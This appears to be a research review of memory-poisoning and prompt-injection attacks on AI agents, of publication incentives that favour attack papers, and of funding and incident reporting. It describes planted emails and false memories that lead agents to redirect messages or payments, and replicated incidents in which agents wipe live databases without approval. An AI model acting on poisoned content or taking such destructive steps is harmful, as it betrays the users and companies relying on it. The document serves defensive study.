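An attacker without access to a victim's agent can still send it something to read. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests this with GhostWriter, an attack delivered in ordinary-looking email. In one example, the email claims that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends messages meant for that colleague to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four language models, agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it took effect later about 60% of the time.

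The saving rate is high partly because these agents tend to save everything they read. Torres and colleagues greatly reduced the attack's success by limiting what an agent saves and screening what it recalls. Checking content only when the agent saves it is a weaker defence. *MemPoison* (2026) found that such checks do much worse once an attack goes beyond planting an openly harmful record. A memory may be dangerous only in combination with another, or only when a particular request brings it back.

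*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the most informative experiment on commercial models, measured each stage separately. The researchers made 700 test cases by combining false memories with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The models used their own memory tools to save between 6.5% (Claude) and 97% (GPT-5.4) of the false memories meant to affect an agent's later actions.

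They then started new sessions without the original document. When the new request concerned the subject of the false memory, a separate memory manager retrieved the memory at least 94% of the time, and agents that received it acted on it 60–89% of the time. For unrelated requests, used as a control, the manager retrieved the memory only 13–18% of the time, and agents that received it acted on it 6–17% of the time.

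Multiplying Claude's three rates for related requests gives a success rate of about 4%. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the stages themselves, success ranged from 3% to 66% across the models on related agent tasks and was at most 5% on unrelated ones. Looking only at the single-stage rates, which are often high, therefore misses a very large difference between products.

The researchers also tried some of the attacks on live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Claude's rate was much higher than its low rate in the main experiment because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked. The test confirms that real products can save such memories, but does not show how often a typical attempt would succeed.

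Adding carefully chosen warnings to the system prompt reduced the saving rate to zero for Claude and Gemini. On the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, the same warnings reduced the rate to 6% for memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, but an attacker who adapted to them raised it to 65%.

Yang and colleagues tracked planted content for longer, over sequences of up to 60 sessions. They put one hostile message into a tool's output, let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, and checked whether the attacker's goal was achieved in each later session. Most tests used GPT-5.6-Luna. When a sequence involved only one kind of work, a simple attack achieved its goal at least once in 15–46% of sequences, depending on the memory system. A version refined for each memory system succeeded at least once in 30–71%.

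How long the effect lasted also depended on the memory system. In sequences that mixed different kinds of work, the attack faded over time in four systems. In the fifth, Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. When Yang and colleagues filled the memories with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack, the share of later tasks affected fell to zero in Letta and to between 1.5% and 5.3% in the other systems.

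### Fifty chances at a 2% attack

An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker gets many chances. If an attack succeeds in 2% of sessions and the sessions are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 sessions is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The table shows how much this probability depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in 50 sessions |
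|---|---|
| Every session has an independent 2% chance | 64% |
| One agent in ten is vulnerable, and the attack works in 20% of its sessions | 10% |
| One agent in 50 is always vulnerable and the rest never are | 2% |
| Each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack | 28% |
| A patch stops the attack completely after 10 sessions | 18% |
| The attacker improves, and the rate doubles to 4% after 25 sessions | 78% |

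The first three rows all average a 2% success rate per session. They differ because repeated attempts add little if the same agents resist every time. An attacker who tries 50 different companies may therefore do better than one who tries the same company 50 times.

The experiment with crowded memories shows this effect in real data. Its sequences averaged about 21 sessions after the attack, enough to calculate the expected result under independence.

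| Memory system | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once | Prediction if tasks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 5.3% | 45% | 68% |
| A-MEM | 4.7% | 31% | 63% |
| Mem0 | 2.6% | 22% | 42% |
| Graphiti | 1.5% | 13% | 28% |
| Letta | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the four systems where the attack worked, it affected fewer sequences than predicted if its successes were independent, because they clustered in some sequences while others had none. The predictions are somewhat too high because they treat all sequences as equally long. But for A-MEM, no mix of lengths between 5 and 60 sessions with the same average could bring the prediction below about 41%, so differences in length can't fully explain the clustering there.

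The same calculation applies to a quick attack repeated 50 times, so repetition alone doesn't justify studying slow attacks. But an attacker only has to plant a poisoned memory once, and the victim's own requests then supply the other chances. The attacker also doesn't have to send 50 suspicious emails, which may lower the chance of detection.

### Why such experiments are scarce

Long experiments need a lot of computing power. *AgentDoG2* introduced a set of 1,000 recorded agent tasks that average 49 tool calls and more than 57,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Six earlier sets averaged between 1.5 and 7 tool calls. Yang and colleagues must have run at least 35,000 agent sessions for their main tests of one model, judging by the numbers they report, and they tested other models as well.

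Attacks that span many sessions are hard to study partly for statistical reasons. A campaign of 50 sessions gives a researcher only one observation of whether it succeeded. Estimating a success rate near 64% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 350 campaigns, or 17,500 sessions. A researcher studying jailbreaks could get the same precision from about 350 short conversations.

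Researchers also struggle to reproduce an agent's state. Baek and colleagues point out that the same model and prompt can lead to different actions if the memory or a tool's response has changed. Repeating an experiment therefore requires the original memory contents, tool versions, permissions and full record of actions. Small differences early in a task can also make two runs diverge, so an attack planned for one may never become possible in the other. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved almost every false memory in a set-up modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer when the documents and memory tools were presented in the style of Claude or Gemini.

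Models change before a long study can finish. AgentLAB tested GPT-5.1 and Claude-4.5 in February 2026. By November, Yang and colleagues were testing GPT-5.6-Luna, and *AgentDoG2* was comparing its detectors with GPT-6.1-Sol. A researcher can keep using an old model with downloadable weights, which makes the results reproducible but less relevant to current products. If the model runs on a commercial service, the company may update or withdraw it before the last session.

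A successful attack is hard to define when no single step is wrong. In the printer example, the agent may have chosen the expensive printer because of the planted pages or because ink really matters. A researcher would have to run the same task many times without the attack to learn how much the agent's choices vary. Several of these studies rely on a language model to judge the outcome, and MINJA counts a change in the agent's reasoning as success. Neither measure proves that a victim would have lost anything.

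### From the laboratory to working systems

The experiments show that memory poisoning seriously threatens poorly protected agents. Live products can save false memories, a related request usually retrieves them, and current models often act on them. The attacker may only need to get the agent to read one document. Wang and colleagues also found substantial vulnerabilities in the six database agents they attacked, including two commercial cloud services. In many of those attacks, one person plants the content and an honest user later triggers it.

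Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on people manipulating AI memory for profit. This sign of real use is a reason to take the laboratory results seriously, though it does not mean that anyone is running the prolonged campaigns some papers describe.

The success rate of such an attack in a real company is much less certain. Researchers usually chose the later requests to suit the planted memory, and many refined their attacks against the systems they were testing. If only one request in 20 concerns the planted subject, an attack that succeeds on 66% of related requests affects about 3% of all requests, plus a few unrelated ones. Real agents' memories also contain years of legitimate records, and the experiments with fuller memories found much lower success rates.

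The evidence for slow steering is weaker. The closest test is AgentLAB's objective drifting attack, which ran for no more than 20 turns and succeeded between 5% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. None of these studies tested an attacker who steers an agent for weeks without seeing its responses and with the company's staff reviewing its decisions. Slow steering is plausible enough to deserve such a test, but success in a short simulation doesn't establish that it would work under those conditions.

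The harm an attack does depends as much on what the agent is allowed to do as on how often the attack works. A false memory about a user's favourite drink does little damage even if the agent uses it 66% of the time, but a false bank account for a supplier could cost a company a large payment even if the agent uses it only 3% of the time. Requiring somebody to phone the supplier before the agent can use new account details would prevent that loss, however many steps the attacker had taken.

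## How publication incentives shape which attacks get studied

Long experiments on AI agents cost far more than jailbreak tests, so researchers have a practical reason to prefer jailbreaks. Conferences may give them another by accepting some kinds of paper more readily than others. Youqian Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the publication system rewards finding weaknesses more than fixing them. Zhang counted attack and defence papers, then proposed reasons for the difference.

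### Counting attacks and defences

Zhang took the bibliographies of 16 SoK papers on AI security and privacy and labelled each cited work by its main contribution. After removing duplicates and works that were neither mainly an attack nor mainly a defence, such as surveys and datasets, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio varied widely between conferences.

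| Venue | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| All security venues | 2.10 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI (general AI) | 0.71 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICCV (computer vision) | 10.00 |
| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 |

Some of these ratios may rest on very few papers. ECCV's could come from 17 attacks and one defence.

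The sample contains only papers cited in a SoK, and which papers a SoK cites depends on its subject. Zhang noticed that the most lopsided SoKs each covered one kind of attack or defence. The counts below sort all 16 SoKs by title to show how much the subject matters. They include papers that appear in more than one SoK, so they add up to more than 1,162.

| Subject of the SoK | SoKs | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
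|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of attack | 9 | 537 | 136 | 3.9 |
| A kind of defence | 3 | 54 | 251 | 0.2 |
| Neither in particular | 4 | 196 | 176 | 1.1 |

The overall ratio therefore depends heavily on how many SoKs of each kind the sample includes. People may write more SoKs about attacks because there is more attack research to organise, but Zhang does not say how many other SoKs could have qualified.

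Two of the 16 SoKs have an especially large effect on the ratio of attacks to defences. One, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences. The other, on defences with a mathematical guarantee, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. With duplicates included, the ratio is 1.40 for all 16 SoKs, 1.10 without the first of these two, and 1.92 without the second. The two SoKs may also explain part of the contrast between venues, since defences with guarantees tend to appear at general machine-learning conferences and many black-box attacks appear at vision conferences. Zhang released the data, so somebody could recalculate the venue ratios without these two SoKs.

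The labels are another source of error. Zhang based them mainly on titles and on how the SoKs described each paper, and reports no measure of agreement between coders. Tools for avoiding face recognition count as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but someone trying to avoid surveillance would call them defences. Swapping the labels in the SoK on those tools would lower the ratio from 1.40 to 1.26.

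Attacks pulled ahead of defences in the yearly counts in 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but this may only be because SoKs take time to write and publish, so recent papers have had little chance to be cited in one. We therefore can't tell from the data whether defences have begun to catch up since language models became the main target.

Zhang also found an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper across 15 other surveys. Averaging the ratios exaggerates the skew. If one survey cited twice as many attacks as defences and another the reverse, the average would be 1.25 even though the field was balanced. Adding up the papers instead gives 641 on attacks and 442 on defences, or 1.45 to 1. This total includes a survey with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers that Zhang's average omits.

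Other counts support the skew towards attacks at security conferences. Apruzzese and colleagues searched whole proceedings instead of following citations, and most of the papers they reviewed were about attacks. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) counted 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on evasion at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security in 2023. The evidence that these conferences publish more attacks than defences is fairly strong, but the evidence for a skew across the whole field is weaker.

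None of these ratios shows which attacks researchers choose. But some of the proposed causes would also favour certain attacks over others.

### One success against every possible attack

An attack paper has to show that at least one attack works. A defence paper usually has to persuade reviewers that no attack allowed by the threat model works. If 𝒜 is the set of allowed attacks, the two claims are:

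- Attack paper: there exists an a in 𝒜 that succeeds.
- Defence paper: for all a in 𝒜, a fails.

A more generous threat model makes 𝒜 larger, so it makes the attack paper easier to write and the defence paper harder.

Eykholt and colleagues describe two defence papers that ICLR rejected in 2020. A reviewer of one called the method a "clever version of gradient masking", meaning it hid the gradients attackers use without making the model more robust. A reviewer of the other asked for tests against attacks adapted to the defence. The researchers replied that they had run such tests and asked how to design better ones, but nobody answered. Eykholt and colleagues do not judge whether either defence worked. Two rejections are also weak evidence about reviewing in general, and both come from a conference where Zhang found slightly more defences than attacks.

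Reviewers have good reason to be suspicious. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original tests had often used a fixed list of old attacks or a general attack method run with little computing power. These defences had attracted attention despite weak tests, so the high standard that Zhang describes is not applied everywhere.

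Zhang cites a SoK by Duddu and colleagues which found that a defence against one threat can increase another, for example by making a model more robust but less private. A thorough defence paper would therefore have to test for other threats, which an attack paper doesn't need to do.

Zhang suggests that reputation adds to the difference. Researchers may remember a new attack as a discovery about how models work, even after a company fixes the flaw, but regard a defence as a temporary repair. This is plausible, though Zhang offers no data on how researchers rate the two kinds of work.

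### New models and ready-made tests

Each new model gives researchers a target that nobody has attacked yet, and showing that an old attack works on it can be enough for a paper. Zhang cites a systematization of knowledge (SoK) paper by Meeus and colleagues, which describes a surge of membership inference papers after the release of the GPT models. Many of those papers used flawed tests.

A jailbreak paper can be useful because people who use the model need to know its weaknesses, but the benefit is smaller when the result was predictable. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post published by ICLR, Javier Rando complains that many papers raise the success rate on vulnerable models by a few percentage points with a variation on a known method. He compares this to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small improvements. As evidence that many of the variations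 add little, he notes that researchers still test defences with the original GCG attack instead of its successors. Some colleagues replied that even incremental jailbreak work trains people who may later make more important discoveries.

Ready-made tests make jailbreak papers easier to produce. A researcher can download a list of harmful requests, run a new attack on several models and use another language model to score the replies. Prompt injection is harder to test well. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that a good test needs a realistic agent with working tools, and that adding tasks takes a lot of work.

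But tests that are easy to run help defenders too, as the reused attack lists in Nasr and colleagues' work show. Such tests can't easily explain why attacks outnumber defences, though they may help explain why so many attack and defence papers concern jailbreaks.

Attacks that run up a service's costs fit this explanation. They are little studied, and none of the public test suites that Iyer and colleagues examined covered them. The lack of tests may have discouraged research, or perhaps nobody built tests because few people were interested in the attacks.

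### Generous assumptions and the papers that follow

Eykholt and colleagues argue that accepting papers with unrealistic assumptions shapes later research. When a conference publishes an attack by someone with full access to the model and unlimited queries, other researchers can treat those assumptions as reasonable, and reviewers then expect new defences to stop the same attacker. Limiting queries or watching for suspicious behaviour seems inadequate against an attacker assumed to have everything they need already, so researchers try to fix the model itself. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular software library, either change the model or filter its inputs.

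Their main example is a 2023 USENIX Security paper about a model for detecting improper access to patients' records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to read a record and makes other requests to hide that access. In the case most favourable to the attacker, they know the detection model and the hospital's whole access log, and nearly all the covering requests and 77% of the requests for the target record escape detection. If the attacker knows only part of the log, these rates fall to 25% and 70%, respectively.

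Even partial knowledge of the requests is a lot to assume. The weekly logs contain about 82,500 requests, so an attacker who knew 30% of them would know roughly 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 requests in a seven-day week. This is probably too low, since one visit can produce several requests and doctors also see what colleagues do. Still, a doctor seems unlikely to learn about 24,700 requests without help from the IT department, and a corrupt IT employee could probably bypass the model altogether.

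Eykholt and colleagues also tested a defence that the usual threat model excludes. They attacked an image classifier and watched for a series of very similar queries, which most evasion attacks produce. Without monitoring, the attacks eventually succeeded in all 100 trials. When a detector compared each query with the previous 50, a gradient-based attack on a robust model succeeded in 7 of 100 trials, and a black-box attack in 13. Attackers could evade the detector by sending enough unrelated images between their queries, but this slowed the attack, and they had to guess how many images to send. Such a defence might be worth having even though it would fail the usual academic test.

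One paper can't show how common such assumptions are. Eykholt and colleagues call this one typical, but they chose it themselves. The surveys by Apruzzese, Grosse and their colleagues provide broader evidence that researchers often test a model alone or give the attacker too much access.

Reviewers do miss other problems. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined research on language models and security and found at least one full or partial methodological problem in every paper. The papers discussed only about 16% of these problems, and none discussed failing to say exactly which model it used. However, the study grouped papers by subject, not into attacks and defences, so it does not show that reviewers are more lenient towards attacks.

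### Deadlines and the number of papers

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, calculate that AI faculty publish more than 4.5 papers each per year, over twice the rate of a decade ago. Each project can take longer than the resulting average of 81 days per paper because professors have several students working at once, but the pace still favours work that produces results quickly.

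They also say that the life cycle of AI research is often under seven months, and that a rejected paper may no longer seem new enough by the next deadline. The risk is greater for a long study, because the model it tested may be out of date by the time reviewers read the paper, whereas a jailbreak researcher can rerun the experiment on a newer model over a weekend.

The evidence that deadlines discourage long studies is indirect, because Chen and colleagues did not compare short and long projects or ask researchers which projects they had abandoned. The memory poisoning experiments also show that 60 sessions need not take 60 days, since a computer can run them one after another. Deadlines are probably a bigger obstacle to studies that follow real employees and customers.

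The number of papers makes careful reviewing harder. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as in September 2024 (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). It then limited each submitter to two submissions a month, but the total still rose to a record 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). These figures cover all subjects. For adversarial examples alone, an automated list maintained at Waseda University added 2,806 papers in less than a year, though some may be misclassified.

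USENIX limits each author to seven submissions to its 2026 security conference. Reviewers with many papers to read usually can't rerun experiments, and Eykholt and colleagues accept that this makes promising defences hard to identify. It should make weak attacks hard to identify as well, so the number of submissions alone doesn't explain the skew.

### Defences that companies keep private

Some defences are missing from the literature because the people who built them had no reason to publish. Zhang cites a systematization of knowledge paper by Nayan and colleagues, who knew of no industry defences for several kinds of model extraction. Companies may have such defences but keep them secret. Facebook's four layers of spam protection would be little known if a Facebook employee had not co-written an academic paper about them.

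Cost is another reason academics study attacks more than defenses. A university laboratory can use ordinary equipment to steal a neural network by measuring the power a chip uses or the signals it gives off. Preventing this may require a manufacturer to redesign the chip, so an academic who can demonstrate the attack may have no way to build and test the defense.

If defence papers are scarce mainly because companies don't publish their defence work, counting papers underestimates how much of that work is done. Rewarding academics for writing more defence papers would then do less good than persuading companies to describe the defences they already use. Published papers don't show how much private work exists, so the size of the underestimate is unknown.

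### Whether defences are scarce because they are hard

Rando and colleagues argue that problems in AI security have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, so researchers struggle to make progress regardless of their incentives.

Adversarial examples against image classifiers gave researchers a precise problem, but a decade of work did not solve it. The attacker could change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, often 8/255 of its full range, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label.

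In a jailbreak, the attacker can write anything, and success means getting a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the answer, but some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. Unannounced updates to a model also make tests hard to repeat.

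Prompt injection is relatively easy to score because a researcher can check whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending an email. But the attacker can still use any text and may act over many turns, so slow manipulation is the hardest to study.

If Rando and colleagues are right, some of the skew would remain even if conferences valued attacks and defences equally. Rewarding defences more could just produce more defences that fail, like the 12 that Nasr and colleagues broke. Incentives can also add to the effect of difficulty, because researchers who need several papers a year have good reason to avoid hard problems that may not yield any.

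### Reasons to accept the skew

Zhang accepts that attacks must come first in a new subject, because nobody can defend against a threat that nobody understands. But researchers have studied adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction for years, as Zhang points out, and the gap widened between 2017 and 2022 as the field matured. This argument is fair for those older attacks but weak for agents, because their memories and tools are new and the yearly counts are unreliable for the period when agents appeared.

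Researchers can also defend simple experiments as a way to isolate causes. When an attack on Facebook fails, any layer of its defence could have stopped it, while testing the model alone removes that doubt. Rando and colleagues favour narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work, because a field that can't solve those is unlikely to solve harder ones. But an experiment that explains how a model fails doesn't show that a nurse could fool a hospital. The main objection to the USENIX paper is that it presented its attack as realistic.

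The number of papers is also a poor measure of their value. Nasr and colleagues discredited 12 defences in one paper. If we counted only that paper and its targets, the ratio of one attack to 12 defences would suggest a field devoted to protection, even though most of those defences did not work. One defence that every email provider adopts could be worth more than a hundred attack papers. Zhang does not claim that the numbers of attack and defence papers should be equal, but we cannot say what the ratio should be without a measure of value.

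### How to test whether incentives are the cause

The skew among published papers is measured, but the claim that incentives cause it is an inference. The ratio of published attacks to defences depends on what researchers submit and what reviewers accept:

published ratio = (attacks submitted / defences submitted) × (attack acceptance rate / defence acceptance rate)

The security venues' ratio of 2.10 attacks per defence could arise if researchers submitted equal numbers of each and reviewers accepted attacks 2.1 times as often, or if researchers submitted 2.1 times as many attacks and reviewers treated both alike. Zhang's data contain only the published papers, so they can't distinguish these cases. Preprints and papers outside the main security and AI venues include 123 attacks and 131 defences. We would expect more defences in this group if reviewers turned them away, but the group mixes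 unreviewed papers with reviewed ones, and the difference is tiny.

Data on rejected papers would show how much of the skew comes from what researchers submit and how much from what reviewers accept. ICLR already publishes its rejected submissions and their reviews, but its ratio of attack to defence papers is close to 1, so it is the wrong place to look for the cause of a large skew. The organisers of the four security conferences could release yearly counts of attack and defence submissions without naming the authors.

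A lower acceptance rate for defences could mean that reviewers were unfair or that the defences were worse. Researchers could check by attacking a sample of rejected and accepted defences with equal effort. If the rejected ones held up just as well, reviewers' suspicions would be a poor guide to quality. Incentives could still matter even if acceptance rates were equal, because researchers who expect a defence paper to be rejected may never write it. Interviews about abandoned projects could reveal some of these cases.

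A change in a conference's rules would provide stronger evidence of whether publication incentives shape research. USENIX tells authors that machine-learning papers for its 2027 security conference must be relevant to systems security, and that it will reject out-of-scope papers without review. Researchers could compare the share of papers that test a complete system before and after the rule took effect, using the other three security conferences as a control. If the share rose from 20% to 40% at USENIX and from 20% to 25% elsewhere, the rule might account for 15 percentage points of the increase at USENIX. But if the share fell elsewhere, authors might have sent papers that test only a model to other conferences instead of changing what they studied.

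The release of AgentLAB in February 2026 is a similar test for slow manipulation. It made some experiments on long attacks easier to run without changing how conferences review them. If many researchers adopt it and papers on long attacks multiply, the difficulty of running these experiments was probably a large part of the obstacle. If few adopt it, the reason could be reviewers' preferences or a lack of interest, and only the rejected papers would help to show which.

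## Ways to direct research towards neglected threats

Funders and conference organisers have limited money and attention, so they need a way to decide which neglected threats deserve more of both.

### Scoring threats

A funder can compare threats by estimating how much loss an extra dollar of research on each would prevent:

value per dollar = H × T / S

H is the loss the threat is likely to cause over the next five years. T is the share of that loss that doubling the total research on the threat would prevent. S is the amount people have already spent on that research. Dividing by S accounts for diminishing returns, because the same grant is a larger proportional increase in a small field than in a big one. Measuring past effort in dollars instead of papers also accounts for the high cost of long experiments.

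Nobody knows these numbers accurately, so each needs a range. The figures below are invented. In the last column, the lowest value is calculated from the lowest H and T and the highest S, and the highest value from the highest H and T and the lowest S.

| Threat (invented figures) | Likely loss, H | Share prevented by doubling research, T | Spending so far, S | Value of $1,000 of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
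| Image attacks (one more paper) | $20m ($5m–80m) | 1% (0.5–2%) | $200m ($100m–400m) | $1 ($0.06–16) |
| Malicious agent skills | $200m ($100m–400m) | 10% (5–20%) | $10m ($5m–20m) | $2,000 ($250–16,000) |
| Long-horizon manipulation | $100m ($5m–1bn) | 5% (1–15%) | $2m ($1m–4m) | $2,500 ($12.50–150,000) |

Long-horizon manipulation ranks first on the central estimates, but if its likely loss is $50 million instead of $100 million, $1,000 of research is worth only $1,250 and malicious skills rank first. If every number is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, independently of the others, long-horizon manipulation ranks above malicious skills only about 43% of the time, because its central estimates of H and T are more likely to be much too high than much too low.

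The image attack can also rank above long-horizon manipulation, at $16 to $12.50, but only if all six numbers take the values most favourable to it. It never ranks above malicious skills. The table therefore supports spending less on image attacks much more firmly than it supports either alternative.

The ranking also changes as a funder spends money. After another $500,000 of research on long-horizon manipulation, S would be $2.5 million and the value of the next $1,000 would fall to $2,000, the same as for malicious skills. A funder with several million dollars should therefore support both. It might begin with a cheap study of how much loss long-horizon manipulation could cause, since that number is the most uncertain and could change the decision.

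Whoever chooses the ranges largely determines which threat scores highest. A funder can reduce this problem by asking several people for estimates before they discuss them, and by publishing the estimates so that others can check them later. It can also keep part of its budget for good proposals on threats that scored low.

### What a report on a compromised agent should contain

Better incident reports could narrow the estimates of harm from attacks that today's catalogues tend to miss. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what companies should record when someone compromises an AI agent.

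One recommendation is to record an agent's whole path to an incident instead of a single input and output. The record would include the agent's messages and written reasoning, everything it read from or wrote to memory, and the source of any outside data. It would also distinguish what the agent was allowed to do from what it did. For example, an agent may have had access to ten tools and used two, or a person may have approved every action without reading any of them. If several agents took part, the record would show which one delegated the task and whose permissions each of them used.

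In Chu's refund example, such a record would connect the fraudulent refund to the note in memory, and the note to the PDF.

The record also has to last until someone notices the attack. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attack that builds up gradually may go unnoticed for that long. The Act also does not say that the logs must cover memory or tool use. Lawmakers have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including these logging rules, until December 2027 or August 2028.

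Under the Act, a compromised system triggers the duty to report a serious incident only if harm results. A company that found and deleted a poisoned note before the agent acted on it would not have to report the attack, although researchers would learn a lot from the case.

Detailed reports create risks. Someone could attack a company to force it to reveal secrets in its report. Even if a regulator published only totals, an attacker could submit carefully designed false reports and work out from the totals what had happened to a competitor. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that public reports use broad categories instead of narrative text, and that people who need to reproduce an incident or use it in court get more detail.

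Proposals for incident reporting are modelled on European aviation, which combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of those who report and the removal of identifying details. Aviation shows that such a system can work, but a pilot usually knows when something has gone wrong, while a company cannot report slow manipulation that it mistakes for an agent's poor judgement. The proposals are expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested whether they change what researchers study.

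### Rebuilding reported incidents

Researchers can already learn something from ordinary news reports. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a system called ROGUE-AI, in which AI agents find reports of agent incidents and reconstruct them offline. Almost every reconstruction has a matched control that lacks only the hazard the report blames. The effect of the hazard on a model is

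effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it).

According to the report on the Replit case, the cause was a database shared between the agent's development work and the live site. In the reconstruction, running the software's tests wiped the live data, while in the control the same tests used a temporary database. Current models destroyed the data in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions.

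The system produced 108 replications of 96 incidents from 253 reports. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18–33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. In the main runs, the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). Wang and colleagues report a figure of 89%, which is generous because it includes 39 replications that reproduced the harm only after the researchers tried older or weaker models or changed the replication, for example by allowing more turns or restoring a detail of the product.

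The result also depends on who builds the replication. When a different AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original replications, the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated in only 6 cases. Two commercial coding agents caused no harm in three attempts each at the Replit replication, because they asked for permission first. The harm rates therefore don't reliably predict how particular products will behave, though the controls are good evidence that the hazards matter.

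In ROGUE-AI's catalogue, prompt injections account for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild. Sixty-two of those incidents had no attacker. In these, agents mostly acted on the wrong target or took a drastic step that no person had to approve. A funder using the scoring method should give such accidents their own row, because research on them competes with attack research for the same money.

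Choosing research topics from incidents favours harms that people can see. People notice a deleted database more easily than gradual manipulation, and only one of the 199 incidents that qualified for replication involved somebody persuading an agent through conversation. The replications also stop after at most 10 to 26 turns, depending on the simulation, so they cannot test influence that builds up over weeks. The incident data are therefore a reason to study accidents more, but only weak evidence on whether to study slow manipulation less. A funder can address this bias by choosing some projects from incident data and others from forecasts of what attackers will soon be able to do.

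Researchers may learn more from studying new situations than from repeating old tests on each new model, as they do now. In a comparison of five models, differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the models explained 2%. However, all five models were fairly recent, and older ones made some mistakes that these avoided.

### How far money moves researchers

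Several funders are trying to steer AI security research. The UK AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, with grants of up to £200,000, and launched the larger Alignment Project that July. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds a red team to test battlefield AI through its SABER programme. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. These programmes are too new to show a clear effect on the literature, so the best evidence about targeted funding comes from other sciences.

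Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for research on chosen topics. Most applicants already worked on similar topics. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money offered had far less effect.

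In an early version of the study, moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a fairly small change of subject, required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract omits this figure but still describes the costs of switching as large. It adds that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

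Winning a grant may do little to change what people research. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) followed applicants to a Swedish foundation that issued calls on specific topics. Applicants moved towards the topic more than similar scientists who had not applied, but rejected applicants moved about as much as winners. Suppose, using invented figures, that winners raised the share of their papers on the topic from 10% to 25%, and rejected applicants from 10% to 24%. A funder that looked only at its winners would credit the grants with an increase of 15 percentage points, when the grants explained about 1.

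Writing a proposal may draw people into a subject, in which case simply announcing a call for proposals is a cheap way to redirect a field. Alternatively, people may apply because they were already moving towards the subject, and the call achieves little. Mancuso and Broström could not fully separate these explanations.

The design of a funding programme seems to affect how far it shifts researchers towards a topic. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (2026), Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues found that US energy researchers who won grants moved towards the funded topic more than matched scientists did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, which deliberately recruits newcomers, and smaller for general calls. Some of those newcomers may have been planning the move anyway, as the Swedish results suggest.

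The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* compares Norwegian and Swiss grants and reports no clear evidence that targeted grants changed researchers' topics more than open grants did. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the rest of the researchers' work changed only gradually. The grants seem to have produced papers on a topic without redirecting researchers' careers, though for a neglected attack, a few good papers might be enough.

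It is also unclear whom to fund. Madsen and Nielsen's *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* compared topic switching among 10,475 British recipients of targeted and open grants. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites that study among the evidence that targeted funding can temporarily draw researchers away from their usual subjects. Its own results suggest such moves could lead to less influential research, and it favours funding people who already work in the area.

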